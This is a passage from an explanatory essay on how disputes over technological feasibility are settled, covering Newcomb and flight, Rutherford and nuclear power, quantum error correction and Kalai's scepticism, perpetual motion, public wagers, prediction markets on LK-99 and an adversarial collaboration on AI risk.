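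Lighthill also wrote that recognising handwriting by machine "appears completely out of reach", yet neural networks were reading cheques in the 1990s. His broad forecast was more accurate. He reported that most people who had studied the evidence did not expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and none existed in 2000. Language models that could do this arrived about 20 years later, and a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

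Lighthill never said such systems were impossible. He did not forecast beyond 2000 because he thought guesses about later years were too uncertain to guide any research decision. But basic research often takes more than 25 years to produce useful results, so his forecast could be right and still be a poor reason to stop funding it.

It is hard to say how much harm the loss of confidence did. Today's systems draw more on neural networks, which Lighthill placed in category C and was willing to support, than on the robots and hand-written rules of category B. But researchers outside category B had trouble too. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped to show how to train networks with hidden layers, did his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, then moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

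## When experts argued that a technology was impossible, where did the arguments fail or hold?

Some critics have gone further than Lighthill and the ALPAC committee and argued that a technology is physically impossible. Such critics were wrong about flying machines and nuclear power, are probably wrong about quantum computers, and have been right about perpetual motion for centuries.

### Newcomb's flying machine

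Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, argued against flying machines in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He repeated the case in an October 1903 essay, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four.

Newcomb imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch case and strong enough to carry a button. Suppose it weighs 10 grams, and its wings can support 30 grams at a given speed. Larger copies flying at the same speed then do as follows:

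| Scale | Weight of machine | Weight the wings support | Left for a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 g | 30 g | 20 g |
| 2 | 80 g | 120 g | 40 g |
| 4 | 640 g | 480 g | None |

The largest copy cannot leave the ground, although it weighs less than a duck. Ducks can fly partly because they move faster than insects, and lift grows with the square of speed. At twice the speed, the copy's wings would support 1,920 grams. Naturalists already knew that heavy fliers have less wing area for their weight. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes a French study by de Lucy that found this in insects, bats and birds.

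Newcomb knew that speed increased lift. He estimated that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, but he could not see how the man would land.

The false premise was that a big machine had to be an enlarged copy of a small one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could change the model instead, in effect by combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed, saying that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". Yet he concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and he considered this as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

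On 17 December, eight weeks after the 1903 essay appeared, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They had built their machine entirely from familiar materials. They stacked two cloth-covered wings and braced them with struts and wires, like a bridge, so the frame was strong without thick, heavy parts. The wings had about 510 square feet of surface, five times as much as Newcomb's flat plane, so they could carry a man at only about 45 feet per second. The first flight, into a strong wind, covered 120 feet of ground in 12 seconds, and this low ground speed made landing much less frightening than Newcomb had supposed. The engine burned petrol and gave about 12 horsepower, whereas Newcomb had written about steam engines and batteries.

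Until 1908, most people did not accept that the Wrights had flown. Only five people besides the brothers saw the 1903 flights, and newspapers printed garbled accounts. When the Wrights invited reporters to a field near Dayton, Ohio, in 1904, the machine had engine trouble and barely left the ground. In October 1905 they made a 24-mile flight, which answered Newcomb's point about long distances, but then they stopped flying for two and a half years. They feared that competitors would copy the design, so they would show it only to buyers who had signed a contract. The editors of Scientific American doubted the flights in January 1906, partly because they thought the American press could hardly have missed them.

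On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew circles over a racecourse near Le Mans, France, in front of French aviators who had doubted him. The flight lasted less than two minutes and convinced them at once. The delay in acceptance therefore had little to do with Newcomb's physics. The Wrights had shown in 1903 that powered flight was possible, but few people had been able to see it. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's "demonstration".

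### Rutherford's moonshine

In his 1903 essay, Newcomb also wrote that a few specks of radium held enough power to start a train. So physicists knew early on that atoms contained a great deal of energy, but they disagreed about whether anyone could get more energy out than they put in.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone expecting power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, in his own laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 MeV, far more than the proton's own energy. But at 0.25 MeV per proton, only about one in a billion hit a nucleus and split it. The rest wasted their energy, so the experimenters had to supply

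10⁹ × 0.25 MeV ÷ 17 MeV ≈ 15 million

times as much energy as they got back. Better accelerators could not plausibly close such a gap, because protons and nuclei repel each other and most protons lose their energy to electrons in the target.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspaper and soon thought of a way around his objection. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split two more nuclei. After 80 doublings, the chain would include about 10²⁴ reactions, enough to use up roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation did not apply to such a chain because it assumed that the experimenter had to use energy to produce each projectile, whereas each reaction in the chain releases the neutrons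 that cause the next.

Szilard patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would work. He tried several without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to suggest withdrawing it. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 MeV. By spring 1939 several groups had found that this process, fission, also released two or three neutrons.

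Ernest Rutherford dismissed the transformation of atoms as a source of power. He was right about every reaction he knew, but he made the claim about atoms in general, and he died in 1937, before anyone had identified fission. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. It ran at half a watt, enough to show that a chain reaction could sustain itself. A reactor first generated electricity in 1951.

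### Why noise looked fatal to quantum computers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both. It also entangles them, putting them in a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. This is a design claim, and the design had an obvious weakness, because stray heat or vibration easily destroys these states.

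In quantum computing, as in mechanosynthesis, small error rates add up over many steps. If each operation fails 0.1% of the time, a run of 10,000 operations succeeds about once in 22,000 tries, and useful calculations need far more operations. Rolf Landauer and William Unruh were among the physicists who raised such doubts. John Preskill's *Fault-tolerant quantum computation* (1997) cites papers by both. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond asked in a title whether quantum computing was a "dream or nightmare".

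Ordinary computers can correct errors by keeping copies. If a computer keeps three copies of a bit and each has a 1% chance of error, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit disturbs it. Qubits can also drift slightly instead of flipping outright.

Shor and Andrew Steane found a way round all three difficulties in 1995 and 1996. Their codes spread one qubit's worth of information, called a logical qubit, over several physical qubits. The machine then measures only whether groups of qubits still agree in certain ways. The results show where an error has occurred without revealing the stored information. Measuring also turns a slight error into either a complete error, which the machine can undo, or no error.

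### The threshold theorem

Correction could add more errors than it removes, because the checks use faulty operations too. For example, if each of three copies is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more copies raises that rate further. The threshold for this simple code is 50%, so voting reduces errors only when each copy is wrong less often than that.

In the late 1990s several groups proved that quantum codes have a threshold too. If physical errors are rarer than some fixed rate, a larger code makes logical errors as rare as anyone likes. Above that rate, as the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) puts it, encoding becomes "self defeating". For the widely used surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, the threshold is around 1% when the checks are also faulty. The size of a code is described by its distance *d*, which is the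 smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information unnoticed. The logical error rate follows roughly

ε_*d* ∝ (*p* ÷ *p*_thr)^((*d* + 1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate and *p*_thr is the threshold. The exponent is the number of errors that must occur together to defeat the code, which is two at distance 3, three at distance 5 and four at distance 7. If *p* is half the threshold, each increase of two in distance halves the logical error rate. If *p* is twice the threshold, each increase doubles it.

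The threshold theorem refuted the claim that noise must ruin every long quantum computation. But it assumes that errors are local and not strongly correlated, and mathematics cannot establish whether real machines meet that condition.

### Dyakonov and Kalai

Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at Montpellier, doubted the proofs' assumptions. In *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?* (2006), he suspected that theorists had implicitly assumed some components were flawless, and suggested simulating error correction on a single logical qubit with realistic noise throughout. In *Revisiting the hopes for scalable quantum computation* (2012), he complained that experts described the theorem without mentioning its restrictions. He titled a 2014 paper *Prospects for quantum computing: extremely doubtful*.

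Dyakonov later added that the state of a machine with 1,000 qubits is described by about 10³⁰⁰ continuous quantities, and that nobody could ever control them. This argument is weak because an engineer has to control the qubits and the operations on them, not each of those quantities. Describing the probabilities of every outcome for 1,000 coins takes just as many numbers, but anyone can toss the coins without controlling each number separately. Dyakonov's complaint about hidden assumptions was much stronger, though it shows only that the theorem leaves open whether such a machine can be built.

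Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, went further and proposed a specific way for the theorem's assumptions to fail. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) revisits the idea twenty years after he first published it. Suppose a machine entangles qubits 1 and 3 indirectly, using one operation on qubits 1 and 2 and another on qubits 2 and 3. Each operation has a probability *t* of completely randomising the two qubits it touches. In the standard noise model, qubits 1 and 3 are randomised together only if both operations fail, which has probability *t*². If *t* is 0.5%, that is 0.0025%. Kalai conjectures that in nature the probability of this joint error remains close to *t*, however the machine entangles the pair.

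If he is right, errors will come in bursts. He proves that in a simple model where every pair of qubits has a joint error probability of *t* ÷ 3, at least a quarter of all the qubits must sometimes fail together. For a large machine, the probability of this is at least about 0.22*t* per round, which is at least once in about 900 rounds on average when *t* is 0.5%. Adding qubits does not make these bursts rarer, and the code could not correct a burst of that size.

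Kalai openly says he arrived at the conjecture by trying to "reverse engineer" noise that would defeat error correction. He did not consider it a reason for others to change their minds, and he names no physical mechanism for the noise. Critics object that entanglement between two qubits cannot affect the noise on them. Kalai replies that it need not, because the processes that create entanglement also create the correlated errors. Critics also object that the conjecture implies absurd noise in large codes. Kalai answers that such codes may then be impossible to build, and his example, a surface code of distance 15, at least gives experimenters a specific target.

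*The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (2011) describes a related objection from Kalai. The proofs assume that each round of error correction stops earlier errors from accumulating, but he suspects that accumulation is a basic feature of noisy quantum systems.

Since about 2013 he has also argued, with Guy Kindler, that ordinary noise is enough to defeat quantum computers without error correction. He says that small disturbances wipe out the complicated part of the machine's output, and that an ordinary computer can imitate what is left. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020), he predicted that recent claims of a huge quantum advantage were false, including Google's 2019 announcement that its chip had outperformed the best supercomputers at a sampling task.

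### Google's test at distances 3, 5 and 7

According to the threshold theorem, a larger code should make fewer errors than a smaller one only if the machine's error rate is below a threshold. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google's team tested this by storing a logical qubit on a 105-qubit superconducting chip. They compared one distance-7 code with the averages for four distance-5 and nine distance-3 codes on the same chip, so a few unusually good qubits were unlikely to explain any difference between code sizes.

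The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 ± 0.02 each time the code distance increased by two. At distance 7 it was 0.143% per round of correction, which implies about 0.31% at distance 5 and 0.65% at distance 3. The distance-7 qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, compared with 119 for its best physical qubit. In a check close to the one Dyakonov had asked for, the team also simulated the codes with error rates measured on the chip's components, and the results agreed reasonably well with the experiment.

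The result is less decisive against Kalai. In his simple model with *t* at 0.5%, large bursts occur in at least 0.11% of rounds. Google's code still failed in 0.143% of rounds, so its error rate alone could not rule out such bursts. The team also ran a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error, at distances up to 29, and its error rate stopped improving at about 10⁻¹⁰. Roughly once an hour, correlated errors affected some 30 neighbouring qubits at once, for unknown reasons. These bursts were millions of times rarer than would be expected from Kalai's model, but the simpler code is a poor test of his conjecture because it does not depend on large entangled states.

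Google was also far from a useful computer. It projected that a logical error rate of one in a million would require a code distance of 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one. At that distance, halving the physical error rate would cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, which is why engineers care about modest improvements in hardware.

### The evidence in 2026

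Other machines have now shown the same pattern. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) reports that errors fell with distance, again at 3, 5 and 7, on Quantinuum's Helios processor, which uses a different code and trapped ions instead of superconducting circuits. The improvement appeared both in stored qubits and in some operations between logical qubits. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports a failure rate as low as 0.0005%. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found an improvement with distance on an IBM chip that outsiders can use over the internet, though only in selected patches of it.

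Errors fell in experiments by three companies on two kinds of hardware, so the drop in Google's experiment is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of one chip. The low error rates on Helios also weaken the case for the error bursts Kalai conjectured, but they don't rule them out. Helios's operations are more accurate to begin with, and under his conjecture the size of the effect depends on that accuracy.

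Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), another Quantinuum team measured about one error in 22,000 per logical qubit per round of correction, but one in 3,600 for operations on two logical qubits. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes simulations in which physical error rates had to fall by half before larger codes clearly improved all three logical operations tested. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*, Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have run short algorithms on up to 12 logical qubits but acknowledge that they did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation.

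Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes the 70 logical qubits in a much-publicised IBM and University of Chicago experiment as error-corrected. But *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the experimenters' own paper, reports only 76 physical qubits, used to detect errors rather than correct them. The team threw away runs in which the checks found a mistake, which cut the effective error rate about tenfold. The share of runs that survive shrinks quickly as computations get longer. If one run in 100 survives, about one in 10,000 will survive when the computation is twice as long.

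The experiment counts against Kalai's prediction that machines without full error correction can't outperform ordinary computers. He has long complained that one can learn little from the score Google used in 2019 about how closely a machine's output matches the ideal. The IBM and Chicago team instead used the built-in checks to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the final state's fidelity (its closeness to the ideal state, where 1 is perfect) was at least 0.349.

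In September 2026 Kalai still wrote that computationally superior quantum computers, and even early milestones towards them, are "inherently impossible". He said there was still no conclusive evidence that anyone could meet a much easier standard, which was to produce half a million samples from a 20-qubit circuit of a given depth, with a score above 0.2 and no help from classical calculations about the expected answer. He also proposed a test of his conjecture, in which experimenters would prepare 16 simple inputs, entangle two qubits indirectly, and reconstruct the noise from the outputs to see whether joint errors occur at a rate near *t* or *t*². He accepted that few people would run it, because most consider the conjecture too unlikely.

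Scepticism about quantum computing has become harder to defend. In the 1990s, sceptics could say that error correction would create more errors than it removed, but experimenters have since observed the opposite. No one yet knows whether this will continue in a machine large enough to be useful, and specialists disagree about which results count as progress. Microsoft and Qolab have proposed four conditions for calling a logical qubit scalable, and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) checks ten studies against them.

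### Perpetual motion

Critics of perpetual motion can appeal to an accepted physical principle, conservation of energy. Kalai does not expect anyone to prove quantum computers impossible, or to derive their impossibility from such a principle. A typical perpetual motion design is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, so that they seem to pull harder there. But in one full turn every weight rises exactly as far as it falls, so gravity does no net work, and friction eventually stops the wheel. Conservation of energy rules out any machine that returns to its starting position and gives out more energy in a cycle than it takes in, whether it uses weights, magnets or a mechanism not yet invented.

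In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines. In McMullin's terms, this was a closure based on long experience of failure, and it became a resolution after physicists formulated the general law of conservation of energy in the 1840s. Experience of failure alone was an unreliable guide. JF Ptak Science Books quotes an 1848 Scientific American article that called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". Inventors had failed at both for centuries, but only perpetual motion violated a physical law.

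Radium looked like an exception to the rule against perpetual motion for a few years, because it gave off heat without any visible fuel. Newcomb wrote that it seemed to "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". Physicists then traced the heat to energy stored in the nucleus, a supply that runs down as the radium decays.

Some inventors have tried to take heat from the sea and turn all of it into work. This would conserve energy but break the second law of thermodynamics, which requires an engine to pass some heat to something colder. James Clerk Maxwell posed the best-known challenge to that law in 1867. He imagined a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference without doing work. Rolf Landauer supplied part of the usual answer in 1961, and Charles Bennett completed it in 1982. In every possible version of the device, the being has to record what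 it sees, and erasing the record gives off enough heat to cancel the gain.

### Every design, or only the known ones

Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible with ruler and compass. Their proof covers even constructions nobody has thought of, because it starts from a property that all such constructions share. Newcomb's own argument lacked this generality, since his scaling law covered only enlarged copies of one machine. Rutherford's arithmetic covered only reactions in which energy must be spent to supply each projectile. Both men, like Smalley in his argument about fingers, drew conclusions about designs to which their premises did not apply.

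An impossibility argument also needs a premise that people have good independent reason to believe. Kalai's conjecture is broad enough to cover every physical quantum computer, but no experiment has confirmed it. Newcomb's scaling law was well established but too narrow. Conservation of energy is both well tested and completely general, so an inventor would have to overturn the law to build a perpetual motion machine.

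Arguments limited to known designs can still be a good basis for short-term forecasts. Rutherford's held for five years, and anyone who had invested in proton beams as a power source in 1933 would have lost the money. The mistake is to drop the words "by the methods we know". One way to check whether an argument depends on those words is to ask the critic what new component would defeat it. Newcomb's answer was "a substance a hundred times as strong as steel" and some unknown force. Since he could give an answer, he should have realized that he had not proved flight impossible. The Wrights needed neither, and flew with spruce, cloth and wire.

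## How long does settlement take, and what shortens it?

Some feasibility disputes end within a month, and others outlast the people who started them. The table below lists effect claims first, then design claims. Where specialists never announced their agreement, the table uses the date of the nearest event that marked it, such as a retraction.

| Dispute | First claim | Specialist agreement | Time between | What ended it | Reopened? |
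|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wrights' flights | December 1903 | August 1908 | Nearly 5 years | Public flights in France | No |
| Weber's gravitational waves | 1969 | About 1975 | 6 years | Null results and errors in Weber's analysis | No |
| Copper oxide superconductors | September 1986 | End of 1986 | About 4 months | Replication | No |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | May to November 1989 | 5 weeks to 8 months | Missing neutrons, failed replications | Reviewed in 2004 and from 2015 to 2019, without reversal |
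| Hydride superconductors | December 2014 | Most now agree, with no clear date | Unclear | Several kinds of evidence, replication | A few sceptics remain |
| Dias's first superconductor | October 2020 | September 2022 | 23 months | Scrutiny of the data, retraction | No |
| Dias's second superconductor | March 2023 | November 2023 | 8 months | Co-authors' request, retraction | No |
| LK-99 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 24 days | Discovery of the impurity responsible | No |
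| Perpetual motion | No single date | 1840s | Centuries | Law of conservation of energy | Briefly, over radium |
| Nuclear power | 1934 | 1939 to 1942 | 5 to 8 years | Fission, then a working reactor | No |
| Machine translation | 1949 | Late 2010s | About 70 years | Neural networks trained on large amounts of text | Yes, after the 1966 report |
| Many-layered neural networks | 1958 | 2012 to 2013 | 54 years | The ImageNet contest | Yes, in 1986 |
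| General-purpose AI programs | 1973 or earlier | About 2020 | Nearly 50 years or more | Large language models | Yes, in Britain after 1982 |
| Molecular manufacturing | 1981 | None yet | 45 years so far | Nothing yet; most work lapsed | Yes, by experiments in 2025 and 2026 |
| Quantum computers | 1994 | Most expect success; no useful machine yet | 32 years so far | Nothing yet | Never closed |

Seven of the effect claims have both a start date and a settlement date, and the median time between the two is eight months. Every design claim except nuclear power took more than 30 years to settle or is still unsettled after that long.

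Settlement can be delayed because decisive evidence doesn't exist yet or because other people haven't seen it. The Wrights had their evidence on the first day, so their five-year delay was entirely a wait for others to see it. The delay over nuclear power was a wait for the evidence to exist. Nobody could have shown Rutherford a chain reaction in 1933, because nobody had discovered fission.

Settling the dispute over quantum computing has mostly meant waiting for evidence. Theorists had worked out error correction by 1996, but experimenters could not convincingly show a large code beating a small one until their hardware improved. Scott Aaronson describes the gap in The Quantum Insider's *Podcast with Scott Aaronson, Professor of Computer Science, UT Austin* (2026). When he entered the field in the late 1990s, theorists wanted fewer than one error in a million operations, while operations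 on two qubits in the laboratory failed perhaps half the time. The gap closed as theorists found codes that tolerate more errors and experimenters got their error rates down to about 0.1%.

Openness lets people see the evidence sooner. Anyone with a furnace could follow the LK-99 recipe, whereas Jorge Hirsch waited about a year for Dias's raw measurements. It also helps when everybody accepts a test in advance, as they did with ImageNet. But openness and an agreed test could not have produced the discovery of fission or the graphics cards that trained the winning network. Those required research, which stops when a field loses its funding.

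Most of the disputes that reopened and changed course had lost funding or interest before anybody ran a decisive test. This happened with machine translation, neural networks and molecular manufacturing. Cold fusion is a partial example, because the later reviews mostly concerned the unexplained heat, which laboratories had stopped investigating, and not the missing neutrons. Where somebody had tested the claim itself, the verdict has held so far.

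### Do experts change their minds, or does a new generation replace them?

Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because it convinces them. If he was right, no evidence could settle a dispute in much less than a generation.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. Among 12,935 elite researchers, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They then used an algorithm that matches papers by keywords and wording to find the small subfields in which each had worked. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose elite researcher was still alive. Both groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so any later difference was probably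 due to the loss.

After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The growth was strongest among the most-cited 1% of papers, where the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 38%. Most of these authors were new to the subfield, and they drew on different literature.

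The stars themselves did not obviously keep outsiders out. Only three of the 452 had sat on a panel awarding federal grants in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They also found signs that fewer outsiders entered a field where the star's close collaborators held such positions.

A leading scientist can therefore affect who works on a subject, but this is a weaker claim than Planck's. The newcomers' papers did not generally overturn what the subfield believed, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about a disputed claim. Its authors also warn against applying the results to sciences organised differently, such as particle physics.

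In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond looked at belief more directly by asking whether younger scientists had accepted Darwin's theory of evolution more readily than older ones. According to Hektoen International, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869, and found that age had no influence. "Little influence" would be more accurate, but even that counts against Planck's idea. Another study found that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

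The quick settlements in the table support the same conclusion, because they happened too fast for one generation of scientists to replace another. One took 24 days, and cold fusion took eight months. Most entrants to the ImageNet contest were using deep networks only a year after one had won it. Scientists must have changed their minds in these cases, or had never firmly made them up.

The leading contestants in a dispute often don't change their minds. Weber never gave in, and Pons and Fleischmann went on working on cold fusion in France. A field can reach agreement without them if the people watching are persuaded. In the disputes that lasted half a century, there was time both for scientists to change their minds and for a younger generation to replace them, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

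### A prize nobody has won

People who are tired of arguing sometimes offer a prize for a demonstration. In the mid-1990s the Foresight Institute offered the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize for two devices that would show molecular manufacturing was within reach. (Freitas and Merkle date it to November 1995, and the Foresight Institute to 1996.) The entrepreneurs James Von Ehr and Marc Arnold provided most of the money.

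Hal's newsgroup post *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (1996) summarised the prize's rules. The winner must build a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and can position things to within 0.1 nanometres, and a device that adds 8-bit numbers and fits inside a cube 50 nanometres wide. The winner must also make 32 copies of each.

These conditions are clear, and after 30 years nobody has met them. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page lists the money as unclaimed. CBN's mechanosynthesis equipment is far too large to qualify. Its silicon probe alone is about 2,000 times the height allowed for the whole arm.

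The prize doesn't seem to have changed anyone's mind, and the fact that nobody has won it is weak evidence against Drexler. Richard Jones thought that real progress might take £10 million a year for ten years. The $250,000 prize would repay well under 1% of that, so it gives a laboratory that could afford the work little reason to compete. A sceptic also can't win the prize, because it pays only for a demonstration that the technology is possible.

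The institute's smaller annual prizes have a better record of spotting good work. David Baker won one in 2004, 20 years before his Nobel Prize, and Fraser Stoddart won one in 2007, nine years before his. But these prizes reward progress on parts of the problem and were never meant to decide whether a molecular factory can work.

A prize can also be too easy to award, because a contest for the best entry can produce a winner even if no entry provides much evidence about whether large quantum computers will work. The QDay Prize was for whoever solved the biggest problem by running Shor's algorithm on a current quantum computer. Gidney (2026) criticised the competition in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*. The organisers accepted the criticism within a day and began looking for other ways to encourage open benchmarks.

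### Two public wagers

In 2012, Aaronson offered $100,000 in *Whether or not God plays dice, I do* for a demonstration that convinces him that scalable quantum computing is impossible in the physical world. Gil Kalai had more or less dared him to put money behind his confidence. The offer stands until Aaronson dies, and he alone decides whether to pay. He advised claimants to convince most physicists first.

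Aaronson's offer was more a prize for sceptics than a bet, since Kalai would owe nothing if he was wrong. It could not settle the argument, because Aaronson would pay only after the argument was over, and he has not had to pay. The offer did show how confident he was, and that he thought a refutation would have to provide a new picture of physics, not just find a gap in somebody's proof.

Kalai's own predictions have done more to bring the dispute closer to settlement. Aaronson credits him for making them and says many other sceptics made none. By Aaronson's account, Kalai expected errors to reinforce one another in machines with 50 to 100 qubits. With a thousand operations that are each 99.9% accurate, about 37% of runs should succeed if errors are independent, and far fewer if Kalai was right. Aaronson says several groups have now run such experiments, and their results matched what independent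 errors would produce.

Kalai does not accept that this refutes him. In The Quantum Insider's *Why noise may doom quantum computers* (2026), he calls the agreement an "encouraging fact" but says it has no direct bearing on his conjecture, which concerns a particular kind of correlation. He still disputes Google's 2019 result, which he grants would refute his other main argument if it held. Asked what would convince him, he said it would take a series of experiments rather than one.

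Aaronson has become slightly more confident that there is no obstacle, and he says this is because Kalai tried so hard to find one and failed.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, bet their reputations instead of money. In late 2021 they each estimated the probability that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

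In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano worked out beforehand how much each outcome should shift an observer's trust. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano did, so if one won, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI won, the ratio would favor Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

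In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true, although the two men had never fully agreed whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year.

Yudkowsky won narrowly, since he too had thought the event unlikely. A commenter who gave it a 30% chance did better than either of them. Christiano had warned that the question didn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", and he and Yudkowsky had chosen it because they couldn't find one that did. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond anything AI had managed. By then, one commenter could no longer remember what the original disagreement was about.

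Still, this was a better design than Aaronson's, because Christiano publicly committed to changing his mind by stated amounts, and anyone can hold him to that. The wager showed who had made the better forecast, but Christiano could concede the forecast without conceding the larger argument.

### What the markets made of LK-99

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. Traders who have better information can profit by correcting the price, so in theory the price combines what all the traders know.

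During the LK-99 dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that two large prediction markets, with more than 2,000 traders, agreed to within 1%. He took this as a sign that the markets were working. But traders can profit from a price gap by buying in one market and selling in the other, which pulls the prices together whether or not either is right.

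By the end of August 2023, prices had fallen from highs in the 40s to between 5% and 10%. Alexander now argued in *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) that the markets had been "dumb" and had followed media excitement. His reason was that the best physicists he knew had been sceptical throughout. He had bet against LK-99 and made a profit.

His criticism is plausible, but it rests on his own acquaintances and one event. An event with a 40% chance fails to happen 60% of the time, so the outcome alone doesn't show that the price was wrong. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines people's probability estimates without trading, gave a 10% chance that the first independent replication would succeed (Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery of room-temperature* (2023)).

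The markets supplied no evidence about the material. Traders changed their minds because laboratories in Beijing and elsewhere had made samples and measured them. Outsiders can use a market to follow opinion day by day, which is useful when the news is full of reports of floating samples, but in this case the prices probably reflected the opinion of the wrong people.

### Putting the two sides to work together

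In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together so that neither side can later call the test unfair. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The study was about risk, but the method could also apply to disputes over feasibility.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The participants discussed their reasons and searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts most.

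Neither group moved much towards the other. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. If the participants judged this correctly, most of their disagreement will remain in 2030, whatever happens before then.

This result is disappointing but useful, because it suggests that the two sides' main disagreement was not about the next few years, so waiting for news would not bring them together. The study was also small, and its organisers had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the participants were unusually hard to persuade. The collaboration changed few minds, but it showed where the two sides disagreed more clearly than the wagers did.

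If believers and sceptics of cold fusion had agreed in advance in 1989 on the palladium, the loading, the calorimeter and the neutron count, a null result would have been much harder to blame on bad technique. Google's group came close to such an agreement 26 years later, but by then most physicists had lost interest in the question.

### The claims nobody remembers

The disputes in the table are a biased sample because they are all famous. People still quote Newcomb on flying machines and Rutherford on atomic power because both men were wrong, but nobody collects the cases in which a professor correctly told an inventor that something wouldn't work.

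This can greatly distort the apparent error rate. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposals, 990 of them rightly and 10 wrongly, and historians later write about eight of the mistakes and ten of the correct dismissals. A reader would find the experts wrong in 8 of 18 cases, or 44%, when they were wrong 1% of the time. The row for perpetual motion has the same problem, because it combines all the failed wheels and magnets that inventors ever built into one case.

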